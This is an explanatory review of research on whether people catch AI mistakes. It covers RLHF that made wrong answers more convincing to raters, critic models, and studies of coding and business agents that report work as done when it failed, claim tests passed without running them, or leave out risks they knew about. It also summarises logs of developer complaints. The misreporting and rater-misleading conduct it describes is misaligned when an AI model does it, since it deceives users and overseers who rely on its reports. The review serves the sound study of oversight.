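2. The researchers trained the models to please a stand-in for human raters. For reading, they tried one reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on votes from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had seen in a pilot that people usually tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.
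3. They then had people judge answers from before and after the training without telling them which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The training barely made the answers more correct, but people approved many more of the wrong ones:

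| Task and training | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | All judgements that were mistaken, before | All judgements that were mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

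The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the change. The detection rate fell from 59% to 35% in the first row and from 70% to 52% in the last. These rates overstate detection, because Wen and colleagues counted people who were exactly 50% confident as rejecting the answer. In the first row, people made more mistakes after the model was trained than they would have by tossing a coin.

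The checkers put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes allowed for reading answers both times. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Training changed the errors themselves. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which people noticed easily. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test a person wrote, but after training they could pass all of that person's tests. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The trained model's programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the obvious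 mistakes that people look for first. In terms of Levine's theory, training had removed some triggers for suspicion.

### What researchers have tried since

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and argued that major bugs probably caused much of the effect. In the reading task, the training software cut the passages so short that the model usually couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model never saw the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can raise its score only by sounding convincing. When they repeated one of the reading set-ups with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

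The original team replied that real raters can't check long documents in a few minutes either, and that cutting inputs short is common in training software. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, and they thought the bugs were less likely to explain most of the effect in programming.

The dispute is mainly about whether ordinary training makes models misleading, and it matters less for how well people detect errors. People working under the same time limits approved far more of the wrong answers, whatever made the answers more persuasive.

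*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a later experiment with the same kind of training. After training, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of responses, a 48% increase. In one of the tests, the model also made more unverified claims and used more weasel words, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements). This supports the idea that ratings and misleading language can rise together, but the experiment didn't measure how many errors people caught.

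### Consultants and a task GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues) studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The working paper came out in September 2023 and the journal version in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). The results therefore come from a model that companies have long since replaced.

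According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts. One group of tasks, 18 steps in developing and marketing a product, was within GPT-4's ability. On these, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality.

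The other task was a business case that the researchers had designed so that the AI would get it wrong. To solve it, consultants had to combine evidence from a spreadsheet and interviews. Without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

The formula from the skin disease study, accuracy after wrong advice = *a* × *s*, gives a rough estimate of how many consultants GPT-4 misled. Here *a*, accuracy without advice, is 84.5%. Of the consultants who would have been right alone, the share who stayed right after wrong advice, *s*, is therefore about 71% in one group and 84% in the other. So GPT-4 misled about 29% and 16% of these consultants, assuming it never helped anyone who would otherwise have been wrong.

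These figures don't give a detection rate, because some consultants may not have used GPT-4's answer. A single case also can't show how detection changes with difficulty. But the consultants had the knowledge and materials to solve the problem, so their errors can't be explained by the task being too hard for them.

### A second model that points out faults

If people miss errors because finding them takes too much work, a model that lists possible errors should help. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries of texts about 2,000 words long. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others. For some of the human-written ones, the researchers asked the writer to include a flaw that was hard to detect and to write down what it was.

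Other participants then listed every fault they could find, with no time limit. Some also saw eight model-written criticisms, which they could adopt or edit. The person who had planted the flaw checked whether participants had found it and judged whether their other criticisms were valid.

| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
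| Complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid complaints per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The number of invalid complaints rose by about 70% because people complained more, while the share of complaints that were invalid hardly changed. Help raised the detection rate by two thirds and added little to the time people took, but they still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

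McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training planted subtle bugs in Python code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece, and could run the code and look things up. Even so, they caught substantially fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 that the researchers had trained to criticise code.

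Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete or edit, wrote more comprehensive reviews than reviewers without help. They also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial faults, though fewer than CriticGPT did alone. McAleese and colleagues chart these rates without giving the values, so the figures from Saunders and colleagues are more exact.

In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's full path began with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT spotted this weakness, which is easy to miss because the function works with ordinary files. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, which was at most a minor fault. A reviewer who can't tell which criticism matters may waste time on the second or dismiss both.

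Criticism also exposed errors in answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to find a problem in one of these answers, a person who read the criticism agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second contractor who saw no criticism gave "flawless" answers a rating that low only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic objected to.

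Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming contest problem was correct, without running the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and on the hardest ones the critics' feedback made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find correct ones to these problems, and the critics couldn't spot the bugs in the wrong ones. Critics may therefore be least useful on the problems where people most need help.

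A critic may also leave out problems that it could recognise. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong, and the gap was not clearly smaller in larger models.

### Critics after 2024

Developers have since built critics into the way models produce answers. *DeepCritic* (2025) presents critics as a way to supervise models automatically, because human feedback is becoming too costly and difficult to collect. *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a critic that reviews every change Google's coding agent Jules proposes before the agent finishes. Such critics may let fewer errors reach users, but they don't make users better at finding the rest. They may even make users less careful, if people monitor reliable systems less closely.

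OpenAI describes a code reviewer that it trained as part of its Codex models. The reviewer can search a whole project and run the code, which helps it find more real bugs and raise fewer false alarms. The developers put avoiding false alarms ahead of finding every bug, because defences often fail when they are impractical. This differs from the 2024 study, in which critics that made more claims caught more bugs.

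The closest recent experiment with human checkers is the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which accuracy ratings from other models raised doctors' scores. This suggests that helping checkers still works with newer models.

### Three meanings of expertise

An expert checker may know the subject, know how AI tools tend to fail, or have time to check. These advantages often occur together, but the experiments give stronger evidence for some than for others.

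Of the things that might help people catch AI errors, knowledge of the subject has the best support. Very experienced radiologists did better than inexperienced ones when given wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Skilled programmers seemed to fix more silent defects, though that trend was weak. McAleese and colleagues also found that reviewers missed bugs partly because they didn't know a particular software library. But people who can get the right answer on their own may still go wrong after bad advice. In one experiment, most consultants could solve a case alone, but those with GPT-4 did 14 to 25 points worse. Yazan and colleagues found that people who felt familiar with a topic accepted more wrong answers.

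There is much weaker evidence that experience with AI tools helps people detect failures. Frequent users of coding agents weren't detectably better at finding defects, and wrong advice misled many doctors trained in AI. The consultants who were given an overview of prompting still did worse than those without AI. The reviewers of ChatGPT's code missed many bugs, even though they came from the group that rated its answers for training. The main exception is the study by Yazan and colleagues, in which people who knew more about AI answered correctly more often when the chatbot was wrong. Learning where a particular system fails may still help, as it did in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues.

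The time people have to check matters, but these experiments don't show how much. In the reading task by Wen and colleagues, passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. Reading one takes 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, but the evaluators had three minutes. The task was possible, since several people without a time limit had settled which answer was correct. But every evaluator had the same limit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of haste from that of difficulty. In the critique studies, people had no such limit and still missed most of the planted flaws in summaries and many bugs in code. Extra time probably helps only people who know what to look for.

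### Experts and routine work

Expertise can also give people a good reason not to check. By the earlier rule, checking saves time when the error rate is above a threshold, which falls as checks find more errors and rises as missed errors waste less time. Suppose a novice's 3-minute check finds 40% of errors and a missed error wastes an hour. The novice should check when the chance of an error is above 12.5%. An expert who finds 80% in the same time should check above about 6%. But if the expert can also repair a missed error in 20 minutes, the threshold rises to about 19%, so the expert saves time by checking less often than the novice. This is more likely in routine work, where errors are familiar and easy to repair. Checking less often becomes a mistake when a routine task contains an unusual error that would do serious harm.

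The doctors who reviewed AI drafts were in a similar situation, and most of them missed the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis in a child. Together with Parasuraman and Manzey's review, this result shows that the claim that experts are protected is too strong, at least when nothing prompts them to use what they know.

The opposite claim, that experts skip checks because the work is routine, rests on weaker evidence. The regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted to checking less at times, but they weren't all experts, and people can be wrong about their own habits. The doctors may have read every draft carefully and missed the errors anyway. To tell whether experts skipped a check or missed the error, researchers would have to give the same experts similar errors in routine and unusual work and record what they checked. None of these experiments did that. Outside the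 laboratory, auditors can run a rougher test by comparing invented references in published papers by experienced and inexperienced authors.

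## What coding agents report compared with what they did

Participants in those experiments could examine the work itself, but someone who gives a coding agent an hour-long job often reads only its short closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. The median session contained 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and the median closing message made four claims. On average, the claims referred to 9% of the actions.

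### Checking a report against the record

The software that runs an agent logs each action as it happens, and the agent doesn't write this log. Researchers can therefore check each claim in the agent's closing message against the logged actions. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent wrote that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent said it had created a pull request when it hadn't.

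Researchers can also run hidden tests, which the agent never sees, on the finished code. These show whether the code works, but not what the agent knew when it wrote its report. An agent may accurately report that the code passed the tests it ran, even though the code fails a hidden test. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of whether agents deceive, counts this as an ordinary programming error and treats a report as deceptive only if the log shows that the agent knew about the problem. *AgentSWE* similarly treats a report as unsupported only when the agent's own records contradict it. The distinction matters for judging the agent, but the user gets faulty code with a reassuring message in both cases.

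Neither comparison includes a user, so they measure how many hidden failures agents hand over but not how many of those failures users catch. Evidence on detection has to come from other sources, such as the complaints users make during real sessions.

### A report of "Done"

Yang and colleagues describe a session in which the user wanted an agent to update an existing pull request that conflicted with the main project. The pull request came from a particular branch (line of changes) in a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project.

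| What the job required | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Merge the two versions of the code | Merged them |
| Check that the code still worked | Ran 225 tests, which all passed |
| Send the result to the contributor's branch | Sent it to a different branch in the main project |

The agent then wrote "Done". It had merged and tested the code but sent it to the main project instead of the fork. More tests of the same code would probably have passed too, so to find the error, someone had to compare where the agent sent the code with where the pull request needed it. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent's first attempt at a repair also went to the wrong place, but it eventually found the mistake.

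### What agents get wrong in their reports

Yang and colleagues sorted 339 of the claims that agents had taken back when users challenged them. They found eleven types of error in four categories:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The "Done" above |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent wrote "All clean" after seeing only how many files a code checker had examined |
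| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a possible cause of missing sound as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a health check of the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit more than one category. Within the largest category, the most common error was claiming that work was complete when a required part was missing (110 claims). In 71 claims, the code failed under a condition the agent had said the code would handle, as with the billing function that ignored refunds. In another 56, the agent treated a small success as proof of a larger one. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin froze on the next attempt.

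These are only the errors that users noticed, so the shares probably understate the types that are hard to notice. The random sample of 435 reports doesn't have this bias. Of those, 62 had one false or unsupported claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, agents claimed that the work was complete in all nine unsupported reports. They admitted partial completion or failure in 21 other reports, none of which conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but they suggest that users should be most careful with reports that mention no problems.

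### Clean reports on failed work

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) measured how often agents give such clean reports on work that fails. The study tested nine recent models on 69 long programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent built on its own earlier code. The agent had two to four hours for each step, and hidden checks determined whether the step passed. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, labeled the agents' closing messages in a sample of 2,157 steps.

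In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no shortcoming. It did the same in 73% of the steps that passed. Overall, 65% of steps failed, so 100 typical steps divide roughly like this:

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean report | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| Named a problem, cited the time limit or gave no final report | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

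Of the 60 clean reports, 34 (57%) described work that had failed. Someone who believed every clean report would wrongly accept about a third of all steps. Not all 34 would be hidden failures, since some of the work might crash on first use. The standard was also strict, because one failed check usually failed the whole step.

The models differed widely:

| Model | All steps that failed | Steps that failed despite a clean report |
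|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |

Much of this spread comes from how often each model fails, but a clean report from Opus 5.5 is also more informative than one from Grok 4.7. Given a clean report, the chance of failure drops from 43% to 26% for Opus 5.5, but only from 86% to 82% for Grok 4.7. The two Claude models named problems in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, and no other model did so in more than 37%.

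Opus 5.5 labelled its own reports along with the others, which could have biased the labels in its favour, although the researchers did not tell it which model had written a report or whether the step had passed. When they had 209 steps labelled again, the labels agreed 94.5% of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent, but they could still be wrong.

Agents rarely failed because they ran out of time, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. More often the agent stopped once the public tests or its own tests passed. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote web page layout software that passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. Only two of the public tests covered that kind of element, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. An agent bases its own tests on its reading of the instructions, so those tests can't reveal a misreading.

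### Reports of success in business systems

Agents also overstate their success outside programming. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program businesses use to keep order, stock and staff records. They gave a coding agent tasks such as filling two customers' orders within a budget, then compared the company's database with the correct result. The agent ran on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now about a year old. It did well on easy tasks but broke more requirements as the tasks got harder. It "almost always reported success", whether its solution was right or wrong, though the researchers give no percentage.

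The agent seems to have learned to assume that its work was correct if the code ran. A badly written command produces an error message, but breaking a company rule usually doesn't. In one task, the agent had to order only from American suppliers. It picked suppliers with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names instead of looking up each supplier's country. Such an order would not cause an error, and a manager who read only the agent's report would have had no reason to question it.

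*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested eight models on simulated customer service requests for airlines, retail and telecom. Software checked whether the company's records were correct afterward. In 36% of the 1,730 failures, the agent claimed in its last message to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A company that used these messages to count completed tasks would count many failures as successes.

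In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, only 3% of failures ended with a false claim. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage such claims, but only these tasks allowed it, and other differences could explain the result.

### Detecting false claims automatically

Software can compare a report with a long log much faster than a person. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the log, using their categories of error. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

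| | Detector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87% | 60% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2% | 4% |
| Alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.1 for the detector and 2.0 for the simple request. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions had a d′ of about 0.6, but their task was different and they had no log to consult. The same team designed the detector and labelled the claims, so the detector and the labels may share mistakes. Some of the detector's alarms were pedantic. For example, it flagged an agent's claim that installing packages had created a file, which the installation normally creates, because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed.

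Other attempts have done much worse. Advani had five older models judge from the customer-service conversations whether the agent had completed the task. The models took confident closing phrases as evidence of success, so none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small model to match claims to logged actions, and its verdicts matched a person's only 56% of the time. It usually erred in the agent's favour, so they drew no conclusions from the error rate it produced. Yang and colleagues may have done better because they used a newer model, or because comparing one claim with the log is easier than judging a whole conversation.

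### What agents leave out

An agent's report can mislead by omitting a problem even if every sentence in it is true, and a detector that checks claims can't find what was omitted. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was fixing Django, a framework for building websites. The agent worked out that on some sites, a person who changed their password and then used another device could get a server error instead of being logged out, but its reports never explained this risk.

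To measure how much agents leave out, Xu and colleagues used 37 programming tasks with four stages: investigate the problem, fix it, run tests, and assess the remaining risks. They built a set of questions, or probes, for each stage:

1. A language model read the full record of the agent's work so far and listed individual facts, such as a failed command or a remaining risk. It rated the importance of each fact from 1 to 3.
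2. The model wrote a question and a reference answer for a sample of the facts rated 2 or 3.
3. Fresh copies of the model answered each question three times from the agent's reports and the user's instructions alone, and three times from the full record.
4. Another copy compared the answers with the reference and gave full, half or no credit.

The researchers sampled some categories of fact more heavily than others, so they weighted the answers to compensate. If a record contained 30 eligible facts about failures and 10 became questions, each of those questions counted three times. They also dropped 56 of the 4,855 questions, nearly all because even readers of the full record never got them right.

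| What the reader had | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal window | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

When the researchers put the questions to the agent itself, it scored 93.6%. The agent could therefore supply the missing information, but only if the user knew what to ask.

Readers of the full record scored high partly because the questions came from that record, and a report that answered all of them would be too long to be useful. But the gap remained on the 125 questions that two models both considered relevant to a supervisor's decisions, where readers of the reports scored 55% and readers of the full record scored 91%. For the 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed the fix, the scores at the last stage were 57% and 92%, even though the user had just asked about remaining risks.

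Some of the omissions were avoidable. When the researchers had a model rewrite the reports from the full record at about the same length, scores rose by about eight points. Two human annotators reviewed a sample of the missing facts and judged that more than half of the gap came from things the reports mentioned in too little detail. The readers in the main experiment were all language models, so the scores don't show how much a person would learn. A person skimming a report would probably learn less, though knowing the project may help them fill in some of the gaps.

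Training agents only to avoid false claims could make omissions worse. Yang and colleagues warn that this would reward agents for saying less, and they propose also penalising reports that hedge so much that they hide real progress.

### Are newer models' reports better?

None of these studies ran successive versions of a model on the same tasks, which researchers would have to do to answer this. Zeng and colleagues compared nine recent models at a single date and found that they differed greatly in how often they admitted problems, so a new model doesn't necessarily write candid reports. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In Advani's comparison, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which was trained to reason at length, falsely claimed success in a larger share of its failures than any other model. Its reasoning tended to justify the claim instead of checking it.

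The only evidence of a trend is an analysis by Tang and colleagues of more than 20,000 real sessions, which Yang and colleagues cite. In it, inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the problems between developers and agents. That share could also have grown because agents were causing fewer problems of other kinds.

Stronger models can still produce fewer hidden failures by failing less often. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of steps and named problems in 68% of those, so it failed without naming any problem in at most 14 of every 100 steps. The average for all nine models was 34. Opus's advantage would shrink if people gave it harder jobs.

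## Logs and surveys of everyday use

A developer who receives a false report from a coding agent may object, fix the code without comment, or not notice. Only the objections reliably appear in session logs. However, the logs record people doing their own work, with no planted errors and no researcher watching, and experiments can't reproduce those conditions.

### Objections in 20,574 coding sessions

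For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 that developers had published from 1,639 software projects. Developers used an agent inside a code editor in 12,231 of the sessions and in a terminal (a window for typed commands) in the rest.

The researchers counted a failure only if the developer objected to it or corrected the agent in the chat. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed such episodes with quotations. In a second pass, it discarded the 46% of episodes that the quotations didn't support, often because the developer had never complained about the problem listed. Two people then checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of the 200 genuine.

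| What the developer objected to | All episodes | In editors | In terminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| It misdiagnosed a problem in the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
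| It did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| It ran malformed commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Some episodes fit more than one row. The third row covers about 3,640 episodes, most of them false completion claims. In one episode, a developer asked an agent to confirm that every part of a task was finished and working, and the agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer discovered the failure only when trying to add an extra IP address, which produced an error because the database lacked the column for it.

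Developers objected less often in terminals (0.051 episodes per message) than in editors (0.132). Tang and colleagues attribute this to people collaborating closely with an agent in an editor but handing it broader tasks in a terminal. That difference may also affect what people notice, because a developer in an editor has the changed code in view, while someone in a terminal may learn of a fault only when the program fails. The low share of faulty code in terminals could therefore mean that agents made fewer coding errors there, or that developers saw fewer of them.

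### What the objections leave out

In 90.67% of the episodes, the conversation didn't show whether anyone solved the problem. In 91.49% of the other 1,504 episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

Agents may correct more than 3% of their own mistakes, because an error that an agent found and fixed before the developer complained would usually not count as an episode. Agents did better with malformed commands, which usually produce an error message at once. They corrected about 20% of the resolved cases themselves.

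The way the researchers chose episodes also affects how harmful the failures look, because somebody had noticed every failure in the sample, often within a message or two. In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. A failure that nobody noticed could cause damage weeks after the conversation ended.

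The logs also omit failures that developers silently worked around, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Some kinds are missing more often than others, because developers tend to complain when an agent breaks a rule they have set but may fix a small coding error by hand without comment. Failures that developers never noticed are missing too. The 22.58% figure for misreporting is therefore a share of complaints, and misreporting's share of all failures could be higher or lower.

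Objections fell by about eight episodes per 1,000 user messages each month between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents may have improved, or developers may have read the agents' work less closely as it got better, which would fit Bainbridge's argument about reliable systems. Misreporting's share of the episodes grew over the same period, and the growth was statistically significant across all sessions but not within editor or terminal sessions alone. Misreporting is more common in terminal sessions, which were concentrated in the later months, so the shift toward terminals may explain some of the growth.

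After a session that contained an objection, the next session in the same project also contained one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Agents may repeat their mistakes within a project, and some developers may complain more than others. Developers may also check more carefully after a failure, as Dissanayake and colleagues suspected from their experiment.

### Interruptions and discarded code

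More than a quarter of those sessions came from an early release of a public collection of logs. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues have since enlarged the collection to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects (*SWE-chat*, 2026). The developers in the collection use a tool that records their sessions and links them to the code they commit (save to the project's permanent history).

In sessions with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and, in another 45.7%, pushed back after it had finished. Pushback is a poor count of noticed errors because it includes changes of mind, such as telling the agent to skip the tests after all, and cases where users supply information they had left out. A small language model sorted the messages, and it agreed with human judges 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback. Interruptions are ambiguous too,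 since in about 15% of interrupted turns the user stopped the agent just as it finished its plan, before it had changed any code.

Users pushed back after 74% of prompts when they were working on the visible parts of a website or app. Only one other group of prompts had a rate this high, and most of those came from a single project. This fits the idea that people object mainly to what they can see, though they also change their minds more about how things look.

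Baumann and colleagues also found that 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit, and that developers deleted about 30%. In the April 2026 release, the committed share was 44.3%, the figure that Tang and colleagues quote. The rise may reflect better agents, but between the releases the number of projects also more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

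Survival is no better than pushback as a measure of detection, because a developer may delete correct code and keep faulty code. Security scans give some idea of what developers let through:

| Who wrote the committed code | Agent's lines that survived | New security weaknesses per 1,000 committed lines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | – | 0.12 |
| Developer and agent together | 55.9% | 0.15 |
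| The agent (at least 99% of the lines) | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Developers kept more of the agent's code in sessions whose commits contained the most weaknesses. Baumann and colleagues point out that a high survival rate may come from better code or from less scrutiny, and the scans make the second explanation more plausible. The scans don't prove it, because the developers were working on different projects and the scanner finds only known patterns. One rule, about how projects refer to outside automation scripts, produced a third of the warnings.

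The collection also lacks some of the failures that users noticed most clearly, because when a developer throws away everything the agent did, there is no commit and the session is not recorded. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73 out of 100 on average. According to Baumann and colleagues, the average would be 59 if these missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero.

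These logs can't be combined with audits of agents' reports to work out a detection rate, because the teams must have defined a false claim very differently. Tang and colleagues found about 0.18 objections to misreporting per session, and Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of work reports. If every session contained one report, developers would have objected to about half of the faulty ones, and if every session contained three, to about 16%. But Baumann and colleagues also cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of the sessions in their collection. With that figure, there would be ten times as many objections as false claims.

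### Checking chatbot answers

Logs are less useful for studying ordinary chatbot use because people usually check answers outside the chat. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, note that researchers have rarely studied checking in natural settings. In their May 2025 survey of 1,503 U.S. adults for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

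Respondents answered an open question about whether they check the results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Another 24% said they checked rarely or never. A quarter mentioned comparing the answer with other sources, and some of them said they looked at the sources the AI listed.

These figures are self-reports, and "checking" covered anything from a web search to reading the text for tone and grammar. Experiments that recorded clicks give a rough comparison. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, 68% of participants visited at least one page outside AI tools, and in the one by Kim and colleagues, 39% opened at least one source. Neither group had chosen its own questions, so the 75% could still be accurate for people who want to use the answer.

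Eleven percent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted something they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who follow this rule may skip the check when an output contains only errors that are hard to spot. These people would still catch visible failures and conclude that the rule works.

People's reasons for not checking resemble those in theories about automation. Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the system. One wrote, "I hardly ever check the results from Ai because it's usually pretty accurate." Others didn't use AI for anything important, or felt that checking cancelled out the time they had saved. Not checking can be sensible for the tasks they described, such as entertainment.

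Respondents also marked words they liked or disliked in sample notices. They liked "Verify the results" about four times as often as they disliked it, but "AI can make mistakes" only 1.5 times as often. Kelley and colleagues advise companies to tell people how to check results instead of repeating that errors are possible. Nobody tested whether the preferred wording leads people to catch more errors.

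People trained to judge sources run into other difficulties. In Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha's *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (2026), 16 academics, from doctoral students to faculty members, used a chatbot of their choice for a research task they had already planned. They thought aloud for 30 minutes while a researcher watched, and were then interviewed. The researchers didn't tell them beforehand that the study was about checking the chatbot's answers, to avoid prompting them to check. At least nine had worked on their topic for two years or less, so they often couldn't judge an answer from long experience.

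The design of the chatbots made checking harder. The academics couldn't always tell which sources an answer relied on, and some answers didn't match the sources they cited. ChatGPT sometimes put references in the text, sometimes gave only a list, and sometimes gave none. ChatGPT and Perplexity also listed more sources than they cited in the answer. Gemini has a function for double-checking its answers, but none of the academics who used Gemini tried it. Visani Scozzi and colleagues didn't count how many errors the 16 academics missed, so their work helps explain why checks fail but not how often.

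### Being answerable for the work

At work, people may check AI output more if they expect to answer for the result. Axios reported in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that service workers neglected to check AI output mainly because "no one was paying attention to the errors". The report drew on *When Humans Stop Thinking*, in which Le and Kunz (2026) ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, 160 of them service employees. They call it "AI complacency" when people deliberately don't check AI output even though it contains systematic errors.

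Le and Kunz give a somewhat different cause from Axios. They report that employees skipped the check when nobody held them accountable for monitoring the output. In a summary for SERVSIG, a network of service researchers, they write that the main cause was neither overconfidence in AI nor a lack of technical skill. Most of the evidence comes from participants who weren't service employees, and an experiment can make accountability much more noticeable than it is in a normal working week.

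Still, the finding fits the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile. People who are held accountable bear more of the loss from a missed error, so a check is more likely to be worth their time.

*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) describes interviews in small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria that support this. A sales and marketing lead said it's necessary to look for references to defend an answer even when it seems "quite correct". Missing sources worried people most when the work was going outside the business, where somebody might ask them to justify a claim. Kelley's respondents gave similar reasons, such as not wanting to send a client something wrong or look stupid to readers.

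*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports a survey in which 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI shifting work to recipients, who had to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the job. One complained that a confident tone hides the fact that nobody has checked the specifics. Fourteen objected to colleagues who sent unchecked AI text and asked the recipient to verify it, because this passed on a job the sender had skipped.

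Recipients look for signs that a person has read the text, and 76 respondents treated stock formatting and phrasing as evidence that nobody had. A stock style suggests that AI wrote the text, but not that the text is wrong. A reader who relies on this will doubt correct work in a stock style (a false alarm) and may accept a wrong figure in a text that someone has polished (a miss).

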